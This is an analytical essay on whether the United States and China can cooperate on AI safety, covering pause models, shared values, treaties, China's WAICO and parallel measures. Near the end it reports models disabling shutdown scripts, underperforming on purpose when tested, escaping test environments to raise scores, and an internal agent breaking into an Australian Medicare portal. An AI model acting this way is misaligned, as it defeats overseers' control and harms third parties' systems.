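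Equality in what each side expects to win, by contrast, makes the agreement last longer. If the leader would get 55% of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only 10.8 months. The agreement is therefore most stable in the model when the follower is well behind but still expects a fair share.

### How far to trust the numbers

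The figure of 18.9 months holds only for a fairly narrow range of beliefs about how dangerous a race would be. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause, but the scenario behind the rest of the model implies about 80% and 2.3%. With those figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible until after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. With a 28% chance of catastrophe in a race, the countries have less reason to cooperate, and the agreement lasts 0.1 months.

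What a cheat would gain by catching up also matters. Gan treats the moment when the follower overtakes the paused leader as a strategic loss. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full three years and then restarted would still be the first to build an AI better than top human experts in every field. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it before then, for example to disable the leader's data centres. The example also fixes the window for the leader's own cheating at 12 months. If that window shrank as computing power grew, the agreement would last 12.4 months.

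Some of the factors the game omits could make an agreement easier. The game treats each review of the pause separately, so it leaves out the steadying effect of repeated dealings. An agreement could also slow the growth of computing power by limiting the production of new chips as well as their use. The response window would then shrink more slowly, or not at all if computing power and research methods both stood still. Baker and colleagues mention such a limit as a costly way to gain time. On the other hand, Gan assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, and secret research of the kind Scher describes could shorten the window even if nobody made another chip.

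Gan's monitoring costs include resources such as staff and equipment but not the secrets that inspections expose, which is the omission most relevant to the United States and China. The value of those secrets could be added to the cost of monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and above 47 no agreement is possible even on the first day. Exposed secrets worth three-quarters as much as the resources spent on inspections would therefore be enough to prevent a pause.

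Losing a secret is also worse than an ordinary expense because the rival can use it. If Chinese inspectors learned how an American laboratory trained its models, China could catch up faster after a breach. Gan finds that halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9; leaks would shorten it. Inspections meant to give the leader earlier warning could therefore leave it less time to respond. A test that releases only "pass" or "fail" may be much more useful for a pause than a cheaper inspection that reveals how the model works.

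## Do shared values hold cooperation together?

Inspections substitute for trust, so governments that trust each other can do without most of them. The United States, for example, does not ask to count Britain's nuclear warheads. One common explanation is that the two countries share values, and some people conclude that AI safety rules will last only among governments with similar beliefs. If they are right, the United States should find it fairly easy to cooperate with Europe but has poor prospects of cooperating with China.

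### How shared values could help

A government's promise is more credible if it thinks the rule is right, because it then has a reason to keep the rule when nobody is watching. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government got 5 points by racing against a restrained rival and 3 by restraining itself too. Suppose it considers this betrayal wrong, which lowers its payoff from betrayal by g points. If g is above 2, betrayal is worth less than 3 points, so the government prefers to return restraint. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which joint restraint is stable. With g at 3 and the other payoffs unchanged, each government must be at least 50% confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Shared values therefore don't remove the need for assurance, because each side still has to judge how strongly the other holds them.

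Common values should also narrow disputes. Two governments that agree on what counts as harm can start by debating how to test for it, whereas American and Chinese officials may first disagree about whether political speech is a safety problem. Values should also outlast changes of interest, because a government that cooperates from conviction, rather than only for gain, has a reason to continue after an election or a recession even if the gain disappears.

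The political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues gave this idea its best-known form in 1957, in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*. They called a group of people a security community if its members believed they could settle their common problems without large-scale force. States in such a community could keep separate governments, as Norway and Sweden have done since they parted peacefully in 1905. Deutsch's team thought these states needed compatible values on the main political questions and the ability to respond to each other's needs and predict each other's behaviour.

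Values can be compatible without being identical. A religious difference may stop mattering once nobody expects the state to enforce a faith. But members of a security community rule out only war with each other, and they can still quarrel bitterly over trade or technology. In 1957 the North Atlantic states also traded heavily and faced a common enemy, so their peace is weak evidence for the effect of values alone.

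A shared ideology did not keep the Soviet Union and communist China together. They signed an alliance in 1950, and Soviet engineers helped China start its nuclear programme. But the Soviet government withdrew its specialists in 1960, and the two armies fought on their border in 1969. The shared ideology may have made the quarrel worse, because each party claimed to be its true interpreter. In 1972 Mao Zedong received President Nixon, who also opposed the Soviet Union but had little else in common with him.

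### Evidence from trade agreements

Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002), in *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, tested statistically whether the type of government affects cooperation. They looked for new agreements to lower trade barriers among members, using 223,568 yearly observations of pairs of countries from 1951 to 1992. They scored each government from −10 (highly autocratic) to 10 (highly democratic). They controlled for the size and growth of both economies, the trade between them, alliances, military disputes, colonial ties, distance, membership of the world trade system, and the leading trading power's share of world trade.

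| Pair of governments | Chance of a new agreement in a given year | Expected number of pairs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 0.57% | 30.3 |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 0.28% | 14.9 |
| Two autocracies | 0.13% | 6.9 |

An alliance between two countries multiplied the odds of an agreement by about 1.9. Changing one partner from a complete autocracy to a full democracy raised the odds slightly more. The amount of trade between the two countries made no clear difference. Democracy therefore seems to encourage agreements independently of alliances and trade.

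The evidence doesn't establish that shared values hold cooperation together. Two autocracies signed agreements about half as often as an autocracy and a democracy did, when they should have signed more often if similar beliefs were the cause. This comparison isn't decisive, since a monarchy and a military regime may have few beliefs in common. But Mansfield and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve values.

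Mansfield and colleagues attribute this to elections. Voters notice when prices rise, but they can't tell whether to blame the world market or a leader who has raised tariffs to please a favoured industry. They may therefore remove a leader over a downturn the government didn't cause. A trade agreement protects the leader because foreign governments will complain publicly if the leader breaks it, and voters can take their silence as a sign that the leader has kept it. Leaders who depend on elections gain most from this protection. The model assumes that democratic and other leaders are equally greedy, so any difference between them comes from institutions.

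Differences among democracies also suggest that institutions and interests affect cooperation. Between 1980 and 2003, democratic members of the world trade system with majoritarian elections or single-member districts were more likely to break its rules than those with proportional representation. In *Political Regimes and International Trade*, Dai (2002) found that two democracies do not necessarily agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy would, because the result depends on what the decision-makers want.

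An AI agreement could reassure voters in the same way only if its members complained publicly about breaches. Voters would learn nothing from the American and Chinese incident channel if officials keep its warnings confidential, and Xi does not face a competitive election anyway. The trade study also counted the agreements governments made, which is weaker evidence about whether they kept them.

### Common principles and separate rules

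Since 2019, governments that profess the same values have been far from consistent in supporting the same texts on AI. If shared values held cooperation together, we would expect them to support the same ones.

| Text | Legal status | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Soft law | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted | Endorsed a close version through the G20 |
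| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Soft law | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | Treaty, not yet in force by late October 2026 | Signed | Signed | Ratified | Outside |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Soft law | Refused | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, 2026 | Treaty | Invited | Outside | Invited | Founder |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of whose members are rich democracies, adopted its AI principles during Trump's first term. They call for transparent, safe AI that benefits people and respects human rights and democratic values, and for someone to be accountable for it. All 38 OECD members, the EU and ten other states, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia, have adopted them, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025). The version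 that China endorsed through the G20 kept the reference to democratic values. Governments can evidently accept such language without changing how they rule, so their acceptance reveals little about their beliefs.

The OECD has had a more practical effect on vocabulary. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define "AI system" in words close to the OECD's, which removes one possible source of dispute.

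The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, tried to turn similar principles into law. Its convention obliges members to protect dignity, equality and privacy when AI is in use, to assess its risks, and to give people a remedy when an AI system violates their rights. The European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. Hoxtell reports that Biden's officials hoped democracies could agree on how governments should and should not use AI, partly because they thought an agreement would help in the contest with China.

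The United States and the European Union professed the same rights, but each would sign only a treaty that its own law allowed. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the American negotiators, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, resisted direct rules for private companies. The European Commission was still negotiating the AI Act and delayed serious talks until spring 2023 so that the treaty would not conflict with it. The Commission could then accept a weaker treaty, because a country that complied with the AI Act would already satisfy the treaty's requirements.

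The convention has large gaps. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each member may choose how to address the risks from other companies. The EU will rely on the AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's own principles, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* takes these concessions as a sign that a United Nations effort may not produce a binding treaty. The concessions also leave out much of what governments fear about an AI race, including military systems.

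By the Council of Europe's count (2026), Albania became the 21st signatory of its AI convention in June 2026. The EU had ratified the convention in May and was still the only party to have done so in late October. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three.

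Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but has so far worked mostly as a signal. Governments gain a good reputation by signing, but ratifying takes parliamentary time. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its members would begin to interpret it and monitor how they carry it out. Signatories already have a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Still, two years is a long time for democracies to hesitate over a text that expresses their own values and exempts their armed forces.

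### Quarrels among allies

The Paris summit of February 2025 is a harder case for the argument. About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security, while Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. Only five months earlier, under Biden, the United States had signed the Council of Europe's convention. The government had changed since then, though American voters' values had not.

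The statement bound nobody, so the refusal and China's signature both had little consequence. A better test is how allies act when rules affect their companies. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU objected to a draft code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which the Commission was preparing under the AI Act. In July 2026 members of Congress urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the EU's digital competition and content laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). That month the Commission fined Google €890 million, and Trump announced an investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

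The same officials have to enforce both the AI Act and the other laws at issue in the July quarrel, against many of the same companies. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, citing the Financial Times, reported that American tariff threats had for 18 months influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies. One European official told the newspaper that Brussels avoids needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that pressure had stopped any investigation. He called the split disappointing because regulators on both sides often have similar concerns.

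Shared values did little to narrow this dispute, partly because each side could appeal to one of them. The Trump administration invokes free speech against European rules, while European officials speak of protecting children and users. Both ideas belong to the democratic tradition, and a government can believe in both without knowing which should take priority. Money also mattered, because most of the large companies affected are American.

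Alliance and common interests still support cooperation where shared values have failed to settle the rules. According to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, the EU has joined Pax Silica, an American initiative of late 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Deutsch's narrower claim has also held up better than the broad argument from values, since nobody expects a dispute over a fine on Google to lead to war. But the expectation of peace is less secure than it was. In January 2025 Trump declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to the kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally.

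### Agreement without common reasons

The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU, at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberately or by accident. They agreed to study the risks together, but accepted that their policies might differ with national circumstances and laws. The declaration set no test, limit or deadline. China attended the next summit, in Seoul six months later, but did not sign the ministers' statement.

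Bletchley therefore shows that governments with opposed values can jointly describe a danger, which is a much smaller step than restraining themselves. Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argues that the United States and China can go further by sharing research, incident reports and simulated attacks on models without aligning their laws. Kyle Chan likewise says that practical steps require neither broad trust nor strategic alignment (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). But Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University, told the same newspaper that agreeing on where and how AI may be used in security would be "a tall order".

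In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on what to do but not on why. One person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature and another because it might yield a medicine, and both can support the same law. Judges can similarly agree on a verdict but not on a theory of justice. People can also agree on a principle, such as free speech, but disagree about which cases it covers.

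Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They proposed that researchers and campaigners worried about AI's present harms could support the same policies as those worried about its long-term dangers, without settling which mattered more. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises their argument, this was urgent because the field was still flexible but its assumptions and agendas might soon harden. Extending the proposal to rival governments is reasonable, though they can also deceive each other about whether they are keeping the agreement.

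Suppose Washington and Beijing adopt the same testing rule. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must test whether it gives a novice substantial help in making any of 20 listed pathogens, and may not release the model if it does. American officials might support the rule because a terrorist could use such a model to kill Americans. Chinese officials might support it because they believe that the state must keep powerful technology controllable and that an epidemic would threaten social order. An engineer can apply the rule without knowing either reason, by checking the amount of computation, running the tests and comparing the results with the limit on help.

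The reasons start to matter when a case falls outside the rule. If a model trained with a tenth of the computation gave the same help, both reasons would support extending the rule, so officials could probably agree. If another model passed the pathogen tests but helped users to organise mass protests, only the Chinese reason would count against its release. A third model might pass only because of safeguards that users could remove once its weights were public. The American reason would support keeping the weights private, while Chinese officials would have to balance public safety against their support for open-source AI.

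A narrow rule with listed tests and a set procedure for changing it would avoid many of these disputes, all of which would return under a broad rule against "unsafe" models. Stix and Maas similarly warn that a badly drafted agreement, such as one requiring developers to "ensure responsible AI development", would only add to the pile of principles with little effect on policy. They also call such agreements a stopgap, best suited to urgent problems on which deeper agreement isn't close. The parties may disagree about whether AI is urgent enough.

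By this standard, the Bletchley Declaration is the less useful kind of agreement, because its signatories accepted a general idea without settling how to apply it in any particular case. An agreement on one precise test would look more modest but would require more of developers.

### China's alternative

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points cover computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and training for poorer countries. On safety, the plan supports risk assessment, testing, shared information about threats and a way to respond to emergencies. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty, which in practice means each state decides what AI may say and do within its borders. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

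Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of other countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO began with 29 members and had 37 by August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by SESEC, a European standards office in China.

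Chinese officials present WAICO as an organisation for countries that the AI powers have left out. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi said it answered a call from the Global South, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Xi also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts this programme of open-source development with an American approach based on export controls.

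Other commentators are warier of WAICO. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying Caixin, calls it a push to shape the rules outside the UN system, although its founders list supporting the UN among its main tasks. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether members with little technology of their own will end up adopting Chinese standards. No G7 or EU country had joined by October. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO could still influence how the world uses AI without any formal authority, though it notes a temptation in the West to dismiss the founding as theatre.

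That seems right, because countries that train their engineers on Chinese models will probably keep using them. But this is an argument about dependence, and WAICO's membership gives little reason to think its members share values. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the testing network that Britain coordinates, and Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran asked for a department of AI ethics and for affordable access to models and computing power, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Respect for sovereignty suits such a varied group because members can accept it without agreeing on much else.

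WAICO has so far offered little on the safety of the most advanced models. The priorities SESEC lists for it are training, industrial cooperation and support for the UN, with no programme for testing models or reporting incidents. China has invited the United States and the EU to join. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that observers consider WAICO a competitor to Pax Silica, so an American application is unlikely.

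### Whether the values come first

Cooperation may create some of the beliefs that later seem to explain it. Deutsch's team thought a sense of community grew partly from long experience of trade and communication. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that officials absorb new expectations while negotiating a treaty. The common definition of an AI system spread in roughly this way, through years of meetings among specialists.

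Governments can also lose what their officials have learned when those officials leave. The Americans who negotiated the Council of Europe's convention worked for Biden, and their successors refused to sign the Paris statement within a month of taking office. European negotiators had written many of the same ideas into the AI Act, which a new government cannot drop so easily. Shared expectations between Washington and Beijing would be more likely to last among technical staff who keep their jobs when presidents change.

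Portugal and its NATO allies began cooperating without common political values. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found the alliance in 1949, but the other members wanted bases in the Azores and all of them feared the Soviet Union. The alliance had worked for 25 years when the Portuguese army overthrew the regime in 1974 and elections followed. That change came from a revolt at home against a colonial war. American and Chinese officials can likewise start with a shared danger, but a working incident channel would give them little reason to expect their political values to converge.

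## Can rivals cooperate without a joint project, a treaty or common values?

Two rival governments can reduce a shared danger through parallel action, with each acting at home. If the United States legally required developers to test whether new models would help users with biological weapons, and China did the same for its own reasons, people in both countries would be safer even if their officials never met. Governments often add confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, which don't limit anyone's weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* describes such measures as less formal than arms control, and a government can take some of them alone.

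### How one side can start

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start cooperating with a hostile rival. He thought each superpower was waiting for the other to make the first concession. Under his scheme, known as GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction), one side announces a conciliatory step, carries it out and publicly invites a response. Under his rules, quoted in the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the steps should cover several fields, and the government should continue for a considerable time even if the rival doesn't respond or tension rises elsewhere. But it should take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step has to be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and clear enough to convince the rival that something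 has changed.

On AI, for example, the United States might promise to warn China, for one year, of every serious incident involving an American model, and invite China to do the same. If China did, the United States could next give notice of its largest training runs. If China did not, the United States would have lost little and could stop when the year ended.

President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments soon signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. Bunn adds that they made matching cuts in military budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons.

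The exchange began to stall that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought it had worked too well. The Soviet Union began to offer steps of its own, and Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood, while West Germany objected and an American election approached. It is unclear how far Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled that the president had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

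### Why the first step has to cost something

A conciliatory step is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile government would have been less likely to take it. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) illustrates Kydd's model with specific payoffs.

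| Outcome for government A | If A is benign | If A is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| A exploits B's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| B exploits A's cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Each government knows its own type but not its rival's. They meet twice, and the payoffs in the first round are α (alpha) times those in the table, so α measures how much the first step matters compared with the main issue. Each believes the other is benign with probability t. If they faced only the main issue, a benign government would cooperate only if t were at least 50%.

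A smaller first step can help when t is lower. Suppose that benign governments cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so that each learns the other's type. A benign government is willing to take the risk if:

t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α ≥ tα

A hostile government prefers to reveal itself, rather than feign goodwill and exploit its rival later, if:

2tα ≥ t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α

Together these conditions give 2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t). With t at 20%, the first step has to matter between 40% and 67% as much as the main issue. A hostile government might take a smaller step just to win trust, and a benign one would not risk a larger one. With t at 10%, the range is 20% to 25%. Distrustful governments can therefore still reassure each other, but the first step must be smaller and fall within a narrower range.

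Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having people play the game in a laboratory. Medium-sized steps worked best, as Kydd predicted. But the players cooperated less often than the model predicts, and even the most credible steps left them quite unsure of each other. Low initial trust also did more harm than the model predicts. The result is discouraging for Washington and Beijing, which start with little trust, though heads of government may not behave like laboratory players.

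### The hotline of 1963

The United States proposed a direct line between the two leaders in December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two countries signed a memorandum on 20 June, according to Miller (2020). They had therefore agreed on the idea two months before Kennedy's speech, although Clinton St. Quarterly counts the hotline among the speech's results. The memorandum did not need a Senate vote.

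The hotline began as a simple telegraph link, and each side had to install and staff its own end. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings about American conduct, according to FAS, an American scientists' organisation. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) finds that Moscow used it much more broadly than the two sides had intended. The leaders used it again in 1979, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and it was still running on its fiftieth anniversary, by then with telephone and email, as the Associated Press reported. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used it since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to DW's *Ukraine war*.

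The hotline has lasted partly because it restrains neither side and each leader decides when a message is worth sending. The AI incident channel agreed in 2026 is harder to run because it depends on companies noticing and reporting their own failures.

### The naval agreement of 1972

American and Soviet warships and aircraft used to harass each other at sea, and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and their navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It was a formal agreement, so it is not a pure case of parallel action, but it limited the navies' conduct without limiting their weapons or requiring either to give up ships. Ships had to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and crews could not simulate attacks by aiming their guns at the other side.

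Incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012). The governments extended the agreement to merchant ships in 1973. Relations were improving in those years anyway, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline.

Naval officers reviewed the incidents every year, away from the press. An American diplomat who attended in the 1980s told the U.S. Naval Institute that a Soviet admiral once admitted a pilot's violation and said the man would be punished. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Pentagon was slow to approve the 1980 meeting, but a legal adviser warned that missing it could let the Soviet Union claim a breach. The American delegation went to Moscow but stayed away from the lavish parties, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). By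 contrast, China cancelled its maritime safety talks with the United States in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. Soviet ships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, and Russian attack aircraft flew low past an American destroyer in the Baltic in 2016. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues in *Beyond Competition* that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation. That is true of the rivalry as a whole, but the change was still worthwhile because it meant fewer collisions.

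### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev had a few hours' warning. The American measures included destroying about 2,100 artillery shells and missile warheads and removing all nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines (Koch, 2018, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated and extended them for Russia.

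The results were large. The American stockpile fell by about half, from 21,392 warheads at the end of 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* cites estimates that the Soviet Union had at least 15,000 short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 and that Russia had 3,590 ten years later.

It is less clear how much reciprocity contributed to the cuts. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials feared that Soviet weapons would end up in the wrong hands. American military planners considered nuclear artillery expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete. The United States was ready to make most of its cuts alone. A Russian legislator, Alexei Arbatov, said in 1999 that the weapons Russia had promised to dismantle were due for retirement anyway. Bush's step was a weaker signal than its size suggests, because each side was mostly giving up weapons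 it no longer wanted.

Russia's cooperation also faded. The two governments exchanged detailed progress reports at first, but Russia's became less informative, and eventually the exchange stopped. Russian officials have since denied that the promises still bind them. Russia still has up to 2,000 warheads for short-range weapons, according to an American admiral quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, and it refuses to negotiate limits on them. The American officials Koch interviewed nevertheless considered the initiatives a success, because they had expected less from Moscow and thought incomplete cuts were better than none.

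### "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2026), Sheehan proposes a version of this for AI. Each government would develop its own tests and safeguards because its own security required them, whatever the other did. Officials would also meet to compare methods and warn each other of new threats, while researchers outside government discussed less sensitive subjects.

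Each side has something to teach the other. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. Chinese regulators have four years' experience registering and testing models, labelling AI-generated content and writing technical standards. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from the regulatory tools behind China's controls on speech, but doesn't want it to copy the controls themselves. To avoid helping a rival too much, the two sides would share methods that add far more safety than capability, such as Sheehan's example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

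The proposal doesn't require trust, common rules or a binding agreement. Sheehan admits that American officials couldn't just believe China if it said it took a risk seriously, but argues that in a detailed conversation they could usually tell whether the other side had thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. This is a reasonable answer to the problem that such claims are easy to make, since officials would find it hard to discuss why a test fails if nobody in their country had run it. But the conversation would only show that a government is competent, and that government could still decide to race.

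Sheehan would also refuse to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because safety work done as a grudging concession would be done badly. This argument is more convincing for research and testing, which need skill and effort, than for a cap on computing power, which inspectors could check whatever the motive. Refusing to trade also leaves each government without a way to get more from the other. In Osgood's scheme a rival earns larger steps by reciprocating, whereas in Sheehan's each side does only what already suits it. Sheehan's approach therefore works for measures that are worthwhile even if the rival does nothing. It cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, and in a stag hunt it can only raise each side's confidence that the other will cooperate.

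### Do the two countries fear the same things?

Parallel measures protect both countries better if they address the same dangers. In the 2024 documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared, Chinese authors wrote much less than American ones about AI that evades human control. That gap has narrowed. On 14 September 2026 China released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* of TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe TC260 as China's most influential body for AI standards.

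Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the first edition, in 2024, raised the possibility that a future AI might copy itself and seek power, and that the second added a sudden leap in intelligence. The third also covers behaviour the industry has already reported. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and some performed worse on purpose when they detected a test. Others broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads.

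American researchers discuss all of these dangers. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts in both countries largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. TC260's framework, for example, lists output that breaks Chinese law among the safety failures, and names export controls by "certain countries" as a risk to the supply of chips and software. Many American officials would call those controls a safety measure.

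The framework is also only guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legal right to continuing access. China's binding rules are separate and mostly concern services offered to the public. The framework is therefore good evidence of Chinese experts' concerns but much weaker evidence of what Chinese laboratories do.

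American signals have had a similar problem. When Amodei called in September for slower development, he also wanted to block chip sales to China and restrict distillation. The state newspaper China Daily called the appeals by American AI leaders a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. This may be unfair to their motives, but Kydd's model would predict this reaction. A suspicious rival learns little from a proposal that also keeps the proposer's country ahead, because it requires little sacrifice from that country.

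### Easy to start and easy to abandon

The most serious weakness of parallel action is that it may not restrain the most dangerous work. The 1963 test ban let both superpowers keep testing underground, and they did. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but did not call for slower development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". American companies are automating their research too. Neither government is likely to stop this while its rival carries on.

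Parallel steps are also hard to check. Neither government promised inspections in 1991, and Corin writes that the lack of reliable information led to repeated suspicions and accusations. A skipped safety test would be easier to hide than a warhead. Governments can also reverse such steps without notice, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

Supporters reply that informal steps survive political change because no legislature has to ratify them. Bunn expected them to matter more as the US Senate became more polarised. The events of 1992 partly support this view. That January, Bush also proposed a treaty on long-range missiles, which became START II. The treaty never entered into force, but the American withdrawals went ahead and continued under President Clinton. However, the next president can cancel an informal step alone. Governments also do not always want informal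 restraint after a treaty ends. RFE/RL reported that after New START expired in February 2026, a senior American official told an audience in Washington that he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep observing its limits.

Steps seem to last longer when they are hard to undo, and this seems to matter more than whether they were ratified. Bush's successors could not easily bring back warheads that technicians had taken apart, and officers in the two navies expected to meet every year. Some AI measures are also hard to undo. A government can't take back a testing method once it has published it, and a testing office with trained staff is awkward to close. But a developer can break a promise not to train a larger model as soon as it has the chips.

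## How can an agreement between governments bind AI developers?

Governments sign agreements, but companies train the models, run the computers and usually have the first evidence that something has gone wrong. When the United States and China promise to warn each other of serious AI incidents, each commits to sharing information that it may not have and that a company may prefer to withhold. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, consider this problem more urgent than the hotline for such warnings, because the leading American and Chinese developers don't yet supply the information the hotline would need. Under international law the state is responsible for keeping the promise, so it must find a way to make its companies act.

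### How a warning travels

In June 2026 OpenAI tested an internal agent by asking it to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

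| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of billions of test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
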